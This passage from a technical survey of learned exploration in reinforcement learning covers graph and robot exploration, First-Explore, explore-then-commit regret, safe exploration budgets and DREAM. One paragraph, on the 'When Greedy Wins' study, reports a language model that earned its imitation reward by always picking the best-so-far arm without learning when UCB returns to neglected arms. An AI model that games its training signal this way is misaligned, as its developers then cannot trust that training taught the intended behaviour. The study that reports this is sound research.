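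In these tests, the network could read the program's source code, so it had the map from the start and only had to find inputs that reached each part. Testing mobile apps is closer to exploring an unknown environment, because the nodes are screens and the agent learns what each tap or scroll does by trying it. With 15 actions per app, the trained policy covered 58% of the screens in real Android apps, compared with 54% for depth-first search. None of the apps had more than 20 screens, so the difference is less than one screen per app. On artificial apps built from random graphs, the policy led by 13 points, but the same random process generated the training and test graphs, and training data rarely matches commercial software that closely.

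### Where classical search wins

Chiotellis and Cremers used nearest-frontier search as a baseline, and it beat their learned agent more often than it lost. Dai and colleagues did not include it among their baselines.

The agent chooses a frontier node, walks there by the shortest known route and then sees its neighbours. For each frontier node, a neural network predicts how efficiently the agent will explore over various future periods if it goes there next. This should let the agent accept a longer walk now to avoid a much longer one later, which nearest-frontier search never does. The score is the number of nodes visited divided by the number of steps walked, so a score of 1 means every step reached a new node. One version of the agent also received a hint marking the node that nearest-frontier search would choose.

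| Graph | Depth-first | Nearest frontier | Learned | Learned with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grids | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Tight clusters, loosely joined | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Trees | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Mazes | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Ladders | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Networks with a few large hubs | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Munich | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
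| Oxford | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| San Francisco | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The learned agent clearly outperforms classical search only on grids. On a grid of 200 cells, it would need about 226 steps and nearest-frontier search about 261. A likely reason is that nearest-frontier search leaves single cells behind and has to return for them, whereas an agent that plans ahead can visit them on the way. On trees, no method can do much better than depth-first search, since the agent must walk back out of every branch except the last.

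The results with the hint show that the problem lies in the training, which did not find a good policy that was directly available. An agent that always followed the hint would have matched nearest-frontier search on every graph, but the trained agent still did clearly worse on ladders, on hub networks and in Munich and San Francisco.

The city comparison has two weaknesses. For each city, the agent trained on a single graph, the larger part of the city's road network, so it saw little variety. The tests also stopped after 500 nodes, which is 42% of the Oxford test area and 9% of Munich's. A greedy explorer looks best early, before it has to return for the places it skipped, so the learned agent might have come closer to matching it if the tests had continued.

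Different stopping rules may also explain why learning beat depth-first search in Dai and colleagues' mazes but not in Chiotellis and Cremers'. Dai and colleagues' agent had only 36 steps, so it could gain by following long corridors and never returning to the short dead ends. Chiotellis and Cremers' agent had to visit every cell, so it could not skip the dead ends.

### Robots that don't know exactly where they are

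An agent on a graph always knows which node it is at, but a robot has to estimate its position, and errors in that estimate distort its map. Chen, Gupta and Gupta (2019), in *Learning Exploration Policies for Navigation*, tested how much these errors matter in 20 simulated houses. Their network first imitated 693 recordings of people moving through other houses. It then practised for 3.2 million steps, with a reward for the area it added to its map and a penalty for collisions.

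When the robot knew its position exactly, frontier search covered more of the house than the learned policy. The researchers then added a random error to each step of the position estimate. At a noise level of 4%, which means at most 1 cm and about a third of a degree per step, the learned policy already covered more, although it had not been trained with noise. Small errors accumulate over 1,000 steps until walls appear in the wrong places on the map, and a planner that relies on the map then looks for routes that do not exist. The learned policy also used the camera image, which these errors do not affect.

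Frontier search also covered far less when the researchers added doors that the robot could pass through, because it treated them as walls. The learned policy's coverage fell only slightly, because it had learned from the human recordings and its own practice that doors lead to more space.

The noise test is hard on frontier search in that the robot never corrected its position estimate. Mapping software on real robots does this whenever it recognises a place the robot has seen before, a correction called a *loop closure*. Loop closure requires the robot to return to familiar places, which an explorer whose only goal is coverage has no reason to do.

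In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning on Graphs for Autonomous Exploration Under Uncertainty*, Chen, Szenher and colleagues (2021) measured how the choice of frontier affects map accuracy, using a simulated robot with a laser scanner in a street and a parking garage. Nearest-frontier search covered the ground fastest but made the least accurate map, because it produced the fewest loop closures. Choosing frontiers at random produced the most loop closures, but the robot travelled so far that the loop closures could not remove all the accumulated error.

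The most accurate maps came from a planner that scores each possible destination by

U<sub>now</sub> − U<sub>after</sub> − αC.

U is the total uncertainty about where things are on the map, C is the distance to travel, and α is the penalty for each metre. A familiar place can have a high score if seeing it again would correct a large part of the map. In the street, the planner covered ground only slightly more slowly than nearest-frontier search.

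The learned policy in this study came second in map accuracy. Its training rewarded it for choosing as the planner would, so the researchers did not expect it to do better. Its advantage is that it computes decisions faster. The planner has to simulate the mapping process for every destination, which takes longer as the robot's history grows, while the policy's decision time stays nearly constant.

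### Learned planners in 2025 and 2026

Recent learned explorers have outperformed hand-written ones in some tests, mostly by leaving the mapping to conventional software. In *GRATE* (2025), by Ni, Liang and colleagues, the robot builds an ordinary grid map, and a program turns the free space into a graph of possible waypoints. A network trained on simulated dungeons then picks the next waypoint. On 200 new maps, the robot travelled an average of 372 m to explore everything, compared with 490 m for nearest-frontier search. But TARE Local, a more sophisticated hand-written planner, averaged 382 m, so nearly all the improvement over nearest-frontier search was possible without learning.

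The advantage was larger in realistic 3D simulations. In a forest 150 m across, the learned planner finished in 20% less time than the full version of TARE, saving about 143 seconds per run. Training took 36 hours on a desktop computer, so the planner would have to explore about 900 such forests to save as much time as its training took, though an hour of computing usually costs much less than an hour of the robot's time. Each environment was tested with only five runs, and part of the time saving comes from a hand-written filter that smooths the robot's path. Ni and colleagues also ran the planner on a real robot in a laboratory, but only once and without comparing it to another planner.

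*Autonomous Frontier-Based Exploration with VLM Guidance* (2026) divides the work similarly. Conventional software finds the frontiers, and a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, chooses one using a picture of each. This method achieved the most complete exploration in all six test environments.

Agents that have to learn mapping as well as exploration are much further behind. *ForagerSim* (Musil, Kotík and colleagues, October 2026) compared two learning agents, a nearest-frontier robot and one human player in simulated worlds containing objects to collect. Dreamer, the stronger learning agent, had only a recurrent memory to track where it had been. The agents earned 50 points per object and a small reward for each square metre they saw. The table shows how many objects each one found, with the area it saw in brackets.

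| World | Objects | Dreamer | Nearest frontier | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four separate branches | 36 | 14.9 (4,330 m²) | 35.4 (9,850 m²) | 36.0 (9,950 m²) |
| Ten houses on fenced plots | 60 | 37.9 (40,100 m²) | 30.2 (43,690 m²) | 58.8 (51,260 m²) |
| Five houses blocked by movable rubble | 20 | 16.9 (15,290 m²) | 0 (15,160 m²) | 19.2 (15,940 m²) |

In the branching maze, nearest-frontier search did almost as well as the human, while Dreamer kept revisiting places. Gradually enlarging the maze during training did not solve this problem. In a related task that required repeated returns to a home location, Dreamer never mastered the full-sized maze, even with training changes meant to improve its memory.

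Coverage can be a poor predictor of reward. In the rubble world, the frontier robot saw 99% as much ground as Dreamer but found no objects, because they were all inside the houses and its map marked the rubble as a fixed wall. Dreamer had learned to push through the rubble. A programmer could add a rule for rubble, but would have to anticipate every such obstacle. In the world with fenced houses, the frontier robot saw more ground than Dreamer but found fewer objects, because it spent time on gardens that never contained any. The human player noticed that the objects were always in the houses and searched there.

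### When a map is worth keeping

All these explorers rely on the finished map staying correct. In *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*, Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026) studied agents that have to find food every day in a grid where the barriers keep moving. The main experiment uses a 15-by-15 grid with barriers in 30% of the cells. One barrier in ten moves overnight, while the food stays in the same corner. The agent starts each day in the centre, sees only the four adjacent cells and estimates its position by counting its moves. About one move in 50 goes wrong without the agent noticing.

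The mapping agent remembers what it saw in each cell over the past few days and learns how reliable such memories are. For example, if 10% of the barriers move each night, it learns that yesterday's barriers are still there about 90% of the time. To plan a route, it samples a possible map from these probabilities and finds a path to a place where it remembers food. It replans whenever it meets an unexpected barrier. If it has no usable plan, it explores by a fixed rule, moving to whichever adjacent cell it has visited least often that day.

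This agent needed an average of 80 steps to reach the food, including the first day, when it started with no information. An oracle needed 15.5. An agent without a map, which could smell which moves led closer to the food and moved at random when blocked, needed 200. The medians for the agents with and without a map were almost equal, at 35 and 37 steps, so the map helped mainly by preventing very long searches. Much of that benefit did not require planning. When the smelling agent used the least-visited rule instead of random moves, its average fell to 99.

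The map became more valuable as the food got farther away, because longer trips have more dead ends and smell doesn't reveal them. In grids of up to 50 by 50 cells, with no movement errors, the smelling agent eventually needed more than 30 times as many steps as the mapping agent.

Movement errors reverse this advantage, because they also accumulate with distance. At an error rate of 2% per move, the agent has a 75% chance of completing a 14-move trip without an error, but only a 36% chance on a 50-move trip. After an error, its position estimate may be wrong for the rest of the day, and it records new observations in the wrong cells. Madani and colleagues found that the smelling agent overtook the mapping agent once errors were frequent enough, and that larger grids could make the mapping agent's problem worse. Their comparison favours the smelling agent, because its sense of smell was always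 accurate.

Changes in the food's location had a similar effect unless the agent remembered enough to find a pattern. When the food alternated between two corners, an agent that remembered only the previous day went to the wrong corner every morning and needed 178 steps on average, more than the smelling agent. With two days of memory, it needed 28. When the food appeared in one of four corners at random, even ten days of memory only reduced the average to 129 steps, because the agent still had to search the corners one by one.

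## First-Explore: giving up reward in early episodes

Most of the explorers trained for coverage earned reward for reaching new places. An agent rewarded only for its tasks will learn to explore only if exploring raises its score during training. In the grid game and StreetLearn it does, because looking for an unseen goal also maps the surroundings. In other environments, exploring lowers the agent's reward for an entire episode and raises it only in later ones. Norman and Clune (2023) showed in *First-Explore, then Exploit* that an agent trained on total reward in such environments may learn never to explore, however long it trains. Their method, First-Explore, trains one policy to explore and another to exploit, and combines them only after training.

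Every test in the First-Explore paper uses a series of episodes in an environment that stays the same until the series ends. The agent remembers the earlier episodes, and its score is the total reward over the series.

### Why the agent learns to stand still

In Dark Treasure Rooms, one of the test environments, the agent walks around a grid without seeing what is in it. Some cells contain an object, whose value is equally likely to be anything from −4 to 2. The agent receives that value as reward the first time it steps on the object in an episode. In the next episode, the object is back in the same cell with the same value.

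The average value is −1, so testing an unknown object costs the agent one point on average. But a third of the objects are treasures with a positive value, which averages 1. The agent can return to a treasure in every later episode and stay away from a trap, so each later episode yields an average of 1/3 of a point. If n episodes follow the test, its total expected value is

−1 + n/3,

which is positive only if n is greater than 3. In a series of ten episodes, an object tested in the first episode can be useful in nine more, so the test is worth 2 points.

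This calculation assumes that the agent always returns to the treasures it has found. Suppose instead that it does so in only a fraction q of the later episodes. A test in the first episode is then worth

−1 + 9q/3 = 3q − 1.

Each test adds 1.7 points to the total at q = 0.9 and subtracts 0.7 at q = 0.1. Exploring raises the agent's score only if the agent returns successfully more than a third of the time.

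At the start of training, the network's weights are random and q is close to zero. Norman and Clune describe what happens next:

1. The agent cannot yet make reliable use of what it finds.
2. Exploring therefore lowers its total reward.
3. Training makes exploratory moves less likely.
4. An agent that hardly explores finds no treasures, so it never gets to practise returning to them, and q stays low.

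An agent that stands still earns zero, which is more than it would earn by exploring a little or exploiting slightly better. Its score rises only after it improves at both, but training discourages it from exploring.

### Separate credit for exploring and exploiting

First-Explore breaks this cycle at the third step. During training, the exploring policy plays an episode, then the exploiting policy plays one in the same environment, and they continue to alternate. Both policies use a memory that contains all the exploring episodes so far and none of the exploiting ones.

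The training algorithm then picks the successful episodes and makes the network more likely to repeat the actions in them. An exploiting episode is successful if it earns at least as much as the best earlier exploiting episode in that environment. An exploring episode is successful if the exploiting episode straight after it beats that record. The designer supplies a baseline score for the first comparison.

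The reward that the agent earns while exploring doesn't affect either test. If the agent steps on three traps and a treasure, and the exploiting policy then goes to the treasure, the exploring episode gets full credit. This works even if the exploiting policy succeeds only occasionally, because its failures don't count against the earlier exploration. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) includes a similar option for language models that search for information, in which selected episodes earn no reward during training.

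A single transformer produces both the exploration and exploitation policies, with a separate output layer for each. After training, the researchers choose k, the number of episodes the agent explores before it switches to exploiting, by running the agent on new environments with different values of k and keeping the one that gives the highest total reward. This search takes little computing because it involves no further training. In the bandit test, five training runs led to different values of k because some runs had produced better explorers or exploiters than others.

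### A slot machine with a safe arm

The simplest test is a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls, where each pull counts as an episode. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. Each of the others has its own average reward, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and individual pulls vary around that average.

The best of nine such arms gives a reward of about 1.5 on average. An agent that tries all nine loses around 4.5 points compared with pulling the safe arm, but can then gain about a point on each remaining pull. It should recover the loss within about five pulls, though random variation makes the best arm harder to identify. But an agent that cannot yet stick to a good arm gets an average of 0 from the unknown arms and 0.5 from the safe one, so training pushes it towards the safe one.

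Norman and Clune compared First-Explore with RL², the network that Duan and colleagues trained on total reward, and with two standard bandit algorithms that need no training. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, with larger bonuses for arms it has tried less, and pulls the arm with the highest sum. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each arm's average reward, based on the pulls so far. It draws a random value from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest value. The table shows the average total reward over 100 pulls.

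| Method | Safe arm pays 0.5 | Safe arm pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 128.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | 122.7 |
| UCB | 116.8 | 116.1 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 117.9 |

Four of the five RL² runs pulled only the safe arm and earned exactly 50 points. When the safe arm gave no reward, so that trying the others lost nothing on average, RL² more than doubled its score. The researchers tuned the training settings separately for each version, so poor settings are an unlikely explanation.

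First-Explore earned almost nothing for about ten pulls, then abruptly began earning nearly the best possible payout. An agent that knew the best arm from the start would earn about 149 points, so First-Explore lost around 21 points by having to find it. Its lead over UCB and Thompson sampling is less surprising given that it had trained on this type of bandit with exactly 100 pulls, while neither standard algorithm adjusts its exploration to the number of pulls left.

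### Dark Treasure Rooms

Each treasure room is a 9 by 9 grid with eight objects. The agent starts every episode in the centre, observes only its own coordinates and has nine steps.

Here Norman and Clune compared First-Explore with three other trained methods, RL², VariBAD and HyperX. VariBAD trains a separate part of the network to form a belief about the current environment and passes that belief to the policy. HyperX adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations and gradually reduces it to zero during training.

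When reward values ranged from −4 to 2 and agents had ten episodes, First-Explore earned an average of 2.0 points. RL² and VariBAD earned 0.2 each and rarely moved. HyperX moved more, but mostly to cells it had already visited, and earned −0.2. An agent that moved at random earned −5.5.

The researchers then raised the lowest possible object value so that exploring would lose less reward. In the last row of the table, no object has a negative value, so exploring earns reward immediately. That version lasts six episodes instead of ten, so its totals are not directly comparable with the others.

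| Lowest value | Later visits needed to break even | First-Explore | Best trained rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | More than 3 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| −3.46 | More than 2 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| −2.83 | More than 1 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| 0 | None | 11.1 | 9.6 |

The third row is the most striking because the rivals learned to explore very little even though an agent could break even by returning to its treasures in only one of the nine later episodes. When exploring carried no penalty, all three moved around and earned at least 7.2 points.

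Training the other methods for longer would probably not have helped. RL² and VariBAD learned to stand still almost immediately. HyperX's reward rose slowly towards zero throughout training, but Norman and Clune found the same slow rise when they made training ten times longer or ten times shorter. Reward rose because HyperX's bonus shrank, giving the agent less and less reason to walk into traps. First-Explore did train for longer, about 50 hours compared with 10, because it was still improving. Norman and Clune do not claim that it trains efficiently.

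The paper also compares First-Explore with an ideal hand-coded policy that explores in the first episode and exploits in the other nine. An agent that visits nine new cells finds an average of 9 × 8/81 = 8/9 of an object. At 2 points per object, this policy can earn at most 1.78 points on average, slightly less than First-Explore's 2.0.

The comparison flatters First-Explore somewhat, because First-Explore explored for two episodes. The same reasoning gives a limit for any number k of exploring episodes:

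(8/9)k × (−1 + (10 − k)/3) = (8/27)k(7 − k).

This comes to 1.78 for one exploring episode, 2.96 for two, and 3.56 for three or four. A hand-coded agent that explored twice might therefore have beaten First-Explore. These limits assume that the agent can reach every known treasure in nine steps without crossing a trap, which becomes less realistic as it finds more treasures.

### Ray Maze and the loss from a fixed switch

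In Ray Maze, the agent must navigate a new maze using 15 distance readings, like a robot with a simple laser scanner. It can turn left, turn right or move forward. The maze has three marked places, each with a 30% chance of being a treasure worth 1 point and a 70% chance of being a trap worth −1. The agent can see these places from a distance but can't tell treasures from traps. Only the first one it reaches in an episode counts, and a series lasts four episodes.

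First-Explore earned an average of 0.47 points. RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot and earned exactly 0 in every test, and HyperX earned 0.07.

The best possible score is easy to work out. Trying a new place yields 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, plus 0.3 for each later episode in which the agent can go back to it. In the first episode, with three more to come, this is worth

−0.4 + 3(0.3) = 0.5.

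If the first place is a treasure, the agent should return to it every time. If it is a trap, which happens 70% of the time, trying a second place is worth −0.4 + 2(0.3) = 0.2. A third try, with one episode left, would be worth −0.1, so the agent should stop after two. The total is

0.5 + 0.7(0.2) = 0.64.

This is an upper limit, since the agent may not always manage to reach a marked place in time.

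First-Explore cannot follow this strategy because it decides on k before it enters the maze. If it explores once, it earns at most 0.5, and gives up after a bad first result even though a second try would be worthwhile. If it explores twice and tries a new place each time, it pays 0.8 points for a 51% chance of having a treasure to visit in the last two episodes, which comes to

−0.8 + 2(0.51) = 0.22.

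In that case, it would keep searching after finding a treasure, even though no other place could be better. The fixed switch therefore loses at least 0.14 points compared with the ideal strategy. First-Explore scored only 0.03 below the limit for exploring once, so the switch may account for most of its shortfall and poor navigation for very little.

### Explore-then-commit rules

Statisticians have studied this kind of loss in bandits, where a rule that tests the arms and then sticks with the apparent winner is called *explore-then-commit*. A company follows such a rule when it shows visitors two versions of its website at random for a week, then uses whichever did better for the rest of the month.

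In *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) calculated the exact *regret* of these rules with two arms. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with always pulling the better arm. Let T be the number of pulls and Δ the difference between the arms' average payouts, and suppose each payout has a standard deviation of 1.

An agent that knows Δ and tests each of two arms n times loses nΔ on the worse arm. It then picks the wrong arm with probability roughly e<sup>−nΔ²/4</sup>, and this mistake could lose Δ on nearly all of the T pulls. To make that risk negligible, n must be about 4 log(T)/Δ², so the testing alone loses about 4 log(T)/Δ.

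The regret of the best rule of every type has the same form, C log(T)/Δ, when T is large. Only the constant C differs.

| Type of rule | C if the agent knows Δ | C if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tests each arm a fixed number of times, then commits | 4 | No suitable number of tests |
| Tests until the evidence is strong enough, then commits | 1 | 4 |
| Never commits | 1/2 | 2 |

With 10,000 pulls and a known difference of 0.2 between the arms, an agent that tests both arms for a fixed period and then commits to one loses about 184 points. Stopping the test once the evidence is strong enough reduces the loss to about 46, because a fixed test has to be long enough to allow for unlucky results and is longer than necessary otherwise. An agent that never commits loses about 23, because it can return to the other arm if the one it prefers starts to do worse.

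First-Explore decides the length of its test in advance, like the worst rule in the table, yet it beat UCB, which never commits. This is consistent with the theory, because the constants apply only as the number of pulls becomes very large, and First-Explore had 100. The constants also assume that the agent alternates between the arms while testing them. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) points out that this assumption is essential, because if exploring could follow any rule, an agent that never committed would also count as exploring then committing. First-Explore's exploring policy can choose each arm based on earlier results, so it can make up for some of what the agent loses by fixing in advance when it switches.

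Rules with separate stages are also practical for clinical trials and marketing campaigns, where results may arrive only at the end of a stage (*Double Explore-then-Commit*, 2020).

### Letting the agent decide when to switch

Norman and Clune suggest replacing the fixed k with a classifier trained to detect when the agent has learned enough. Others have tried simpler triggers. *When should agents explore?* (Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2021) was an early study of what should trigger a switch. It used Atari games and let the agent change modes within an episode.

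*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer trained to imitate a teacher that switches from exploring to exploiting once it finds a reward. In a dark grid with a hidden goal, the teacher searches until it first earns a reward, then takes the shortest known route that has caused no harm. In Ray Maze, an agent using the same trigger would follow the ideal strategy for the first two episodes but keep searching in the third, when the expected gain is negative. A good switching rule has to depend on both what the agent has found and how many episodes remain.

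*Learning Actionable Information Landscapes for Multimodal Active Sensing in Hawkmoths* (2026) describes an agent that searches for a flower's nectar and can switch from exploration to exploitation and back. The agent keeps a running average of its uncertainty. It explores until the average falls below a lower threshold, and starts exploring again if the average later rises above a higher one. The gap between the thresholds keeps it from switching at every small change. Returning to exploration could be useful whenever the environment may change after the agent has mapped it.

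*Learning When to Switch* (Tava, 2025) compares fixed and adjustable thresholds for switching from exploring a maze to heading for a target. The agent knows where the target is but not where the walls are. It explores in a spiral, then heads for the target by the shortest route it can find. In mazes of 64 by 64 cells, an agent that switched after covering 40% of the maze took an average of 227 seconds, and one that adjusted its threshold between 20% and 60% along the way took 161 seconds. An agent that never switched took 359 seconds.

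The adjustable agent chose thresholds of 20% to 30% in simple mazes and 50% to 60% in complex ones, which suggests that no single value suits both. But Tava tested only one fixed threshold, on ten mazes of each size, so a better fixed value might have removed much of the adjustable agent's advantage. The agent's training reward also included a hand-written bonus for switching at thresholds between 30% and 50%, so it didn't rely on its results alone to learn when to switch.

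### Exploring for the sake of later exploring

First-Explore credits its exploring policy only for the exploiting episode right after each exploring episode, so training doesn't reward the policy for making the next exploring episode more useful.

Norman and Clune illustrate the problem with an explorer who has four days to search a plain and must start from the centre every morning. On the first day, walking outwards in a spiral covers as much new ground as searching one quarter of the plain thoroughly, so an explorer who considers only that day has no reason to prefer either plan. But after the spiral, the explorer has to cross familiar ground every morning to reach anything new, whereas an explorer who began with one quarter can search a fresh quarter each day without crossing old ground.

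The loss should be small when the agent explores for only an episode or two, as in the treasure rooms, but it would matter more in a large environment that takes many episodes to map. Norman and Clune propose crediting each exploring episode with a weighted sum of the rewards from all later exploiting episodes. This would make the credit less precise, since a late success could be due to any of the exploring episodes before it.

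### Cases where total reward is enough

Agents trained on total reward can still explore. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* gave a language model up to three attempts at each problem, and success on each later attempt counted 60% as much as success on the one before. The model solved 44% of Minesweeper boards on its first attempt, compared with 52% for the best model trained on single attempts. By the third attempt, it had solved 74% and the other model had solved 55%. Results in a simulated online shop followed the same pattern.

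This model learned to accept a lower success rate at first in return for a higher one later, which RL² failed to do in Norman and Clune's tests. This may be because the language model had less to lose by exploring. Before training, it solved fewer than 5% of the Minesweeper boards on its first attempt, so exploring could hardly lower its score. In the bandit, RL² could earn 0.5 on every pull from the start without learning anything.

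A milder version of the problem can still occur in language models. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on bandits with five arms. They counted how often a model permanently stopped using the best arm within the first 50 of 300 pulls. The untrained model never did this in 64 games. A model trained to imitate UCB did it in five games, and UCB itself did it in two. The trained model still earned slightly more reward on average than UCB and much more than the untrained model.

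These counts are small, but the model's written reasoning helps to explain them. UCB's bonus for a neglected arm grows as the game goes on, so UCB always returns to that arm eventually. The trained model used a formula in which the bonus depends only on how often it has pulled that arm, so an arm that starts badly can keep the same low score forever. Chen and colleagues trace this greediness to the training reward, which the model earned whenever its choice matched UCB's. As a game goes on and uncertainty shrinks, UCB increasingly picks the arm with the best average so far. The model could therefore earn much of its reward by always picking that arm, without learning when UCB goes back to a neglected one.

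### Harm done while exploring

First-Explore learns to explore because it ignores the reward lost along the way, so penalties have almost no effect on how it explores. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that tries out a new recipe in someone's home. A large negative reward for starting a fire would not affect the exploring policy, because only reward in the next exploiting episode counts. They suggest adding a separate safety penalty to the exploring policy's training. An agent that had practised in simulation with such a penalty might explore more safely than one that had to learn about each danger by trial and error.

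Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, treat harm as a cost that the agent must keep within a budget. If G<sub>k</sub> is the reward in episode k, C<sub>k</sub> the harm done in it and δ the budget, the agent has to

maximise E[G<sub>1</sub> + … + G<sub>K</sub>], subject to E[C<sub>k</sub>] ≤ δ for every k.

The limit applies to each episode separately, so the agent cannot do a lot of damage in the first episode and make up for it by being careful afterwards. Training penalizes only expected harm above the limit, so the agent can explore within it without penalty. This may be one reason this agent learned to explore even though it trained on total reward.

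One of their tests is a 9 by 9 grid with a hidden goal and 25 hidden obstacles, each of which adds 1 to the harm when the agent steps on it. The researchers trained the agent on grids with the goal and obstacles mostly near the centre, then tested it on grids with them mostly near the edges. The agent earned more reward and did less harm as the episodes went on, and nearly all episodes stayed within the harm budget. A larger budget consistently led to more reward in all five test environments, so the safety limit reduces what the agent can find or use.

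Kwon and colleagues added a correction that applies while the agent is exploring. Their network predicts the immediate harm ĉ of each action and multiplies the action's probability by e<sup>−λĉ</sup>. A higher λ makes the agent more cautious. It starts at zero, rises after an episode that exceeds the harm budget, and falls after one that stays below it.

The correction reduced the share of episodes over budget in all five environments, compared with keeping λ at zero. With a simulated four-legged robot that had to discover a hidden speed limit, the share fell from 21% to 18%, but the average excess over the budget rose from 1.6 to 2.2 because the remaining violations were more serious. The correction accounts only for an action's immediate harm, so it cannot steer the agent away from a safe step that leads to a dangerous place. It also takes effect only after an episode has gone over budget.

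A budget of this kind suits scratches and minor collisions, which are acceptable while an agent learns where the obstacles are. It protects much less against a kitchen fire, where even one mistake is unacceptable. An agent would have to know about such a danger before it started exploring.

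## Does exploration need its own training objective? DREAM and a greedy alternative

First-Explore trains a separate exploring policy because, in its test environments, exploring lowers the reward that ordinary training maximises. If the first episode in every new environment doesn't count towards the agent's score, the agent loses nothing by exploring and only has to work out what to look for. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, found that even then, training on the reward from later episodes often isn't enough. Their agent, DREAM, learns to explore from a separate reward for exploration. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* argues instead that an agent trained only to exploit will learn to explore under the right conditions.

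### Leaving the first episodes out of the score

An early method for this setting is E-RL², which Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, adapted from RL². The network plays several episodes in each environment, some for exploring and the rest for exploiting, and sees the rewards in all of them. But when the training algorithm works out how good an action was, it sets the rewards from exploring episodes to zero. The return from step i onwards is

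R<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j≥i</sub> γ<sup>j</sup> r<sub>j</sub> χ<sub>j</sub>,

where r<sub>j</sub> is the reward at step j, and χ<sub>j</sub> is 0 in an exploring episode and 1 in an exploiting one. An exploratory action therefore gets credit only through what the agent earns later.

Stadie and colleagues tested this in Krazy World, a grid game in which the meaning of each colour and the effect of each control can change between environments, so a blue tile might give energy in one grid and kill the agent in another. After three episodes of exploring, E-RL² had the best final score of the four methods compared. RL² scored poorly because, as its recorded moves showed, it stopped exploring once it had found one goal square. E-RL² also solved many mazes of 20 by 20 squares, while RL² solved only a few.

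Stadie and colleagues call E-RL² "less principled" than a related method they derived mathematically, and they don't prove that it leads to good exploration. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* later used a similar option, which helped on a dataset whose questions need several rounds of searching.

### Why free exploration can still fail

In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the agent has to collect an object of the right colour. A sign behind a barrier names the colour, which is red, green or blue. The agent gains 1 point for the right object and loses 1 for a wrong one.

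At the start of training, the exploiting policy hasn't learned what the sign means. If it picks a colour at random, it loses a third of a point on average, so it learns to avoid all the objects and earn zero. Reading the sign then makes no difference to the score, so training doesn't reward the exploring policy for reading it. As a result, the exploiting policy rarely has the sign in its memory and cannot learn to use it.

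Liu and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem. Judging whether exploration was useful requires a policy that can exploit what it found, and learning to exploit requires the information that good exploration provides. E-RL² removes the penalty for exploring, but the exploring policy still has no incentive to explore until the exploiting policy improves. *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same difficulty in robots that must identify their task while learning how to move.

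### How DREAM separates the two

DREAM relies on a label for each training environment, such as a number for each kitchen in which a robot practises. The label describes nothing about the kitchen, but a network can learn what goes with it, for example that the eggs in kitchen 17 are in the left-hand fridge. Training has two parts, which run side by side:

1. **Learning what matters.** An encoder turns the label μ into a list of numbers z, and the exploiting policy uses z to choose its actions. It can therefore learn to exploit before the agent has learned to explore.
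2. **Learning to find it.** A decoder looks at the exploring episode so far and tries to guess z. The exploring policy earns reward for each step that improves the guess.

The encoder and the exploiting policy maximise

E[V(z; μ)] − λ I(z; μ),

where V is the reward from exploiting and I is mutual information, the amount that z reveals about the label. The constant λ sets the penalty for each unit of information, so the encoder learns to leave out facts that do not help the exploiting policy earn more.

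If τ<sub>t</sub> is the record of the exploring episode up to step t, and q(z | τ<sub>t</sub>) the probability that the decoder gives to the true z, the exploring policy's reward for that step is

log q(z | τ<sub>t</sub>) − log q(z | τ<sub>t−1</sub>) − c.

The small penalty c discourages wasted steps. In a new environment, where the label is uninformative, the agent explores first and then gives the exploiting policy the decoder's estimate in place of z.

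Another test shows what this reward encourages. Four coloured buses lead to four possible goals, and their destinations change between environments. There are 24 possible arrangements, so the agent needs log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits to identify the right one. The first bus ride provides 2 bits because it rules out three of four destinations. The second provides 1.6 and the third 1. The fourth provides none because only one destination is left. The best policy is therefore to ride three buses and infer where the last one goes, which DREAM learned to do.

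Liu and colleagues proved that if the networks are flexible enough and the exploring episode is long enough, the policies that maximise the two objectives earn as much reward as a policy that knows the label. The proof does not guarantee that training finds these policies, and it does not cover exploring episodes that are too short to find everything useful. Mutual information measures how much the agent learns, regardless of how much reward that knowledge helps it earn, so an agent short of time might learn two minor facts instead of one important one.

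### How much training the separation saves

To compare DREAM with RL², Liu and colleagues analysed an environment that works like a pair of combination locks. One sequence of actions in the exploring episode reveals the label. Each label has its own winning sequence in the exploiting episode, and every other sequence earns nothing.

Suppose an episode has three steps and the agent has four actions, which gives 64 possible sequences. An agent that acts at random finds the revealing sequence in one trial out of 64. RL² can learn that this sequence is useful only if it also happens to play the winning sequence afterwards, and the chance of both is one in 4,096. To be sure of the revealing sequence's value, it needs to play both in every training environment. DREAM's decoder can recognise the revealing sequence whatever the agent does next.

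With A actions, H steps and M environments, the number of trials needed to learn the best exploring policy grows as

- A<sup>H</sup> log A<sup>H</sup> at most for DREAM, and
- A<sup>2H</sup> M log A<sup>H</sup> at least for RL².

The ratio is A<sup>H</sup>M. With 64 environments in the example, DREAM needs about 4,096 times fewer trials.

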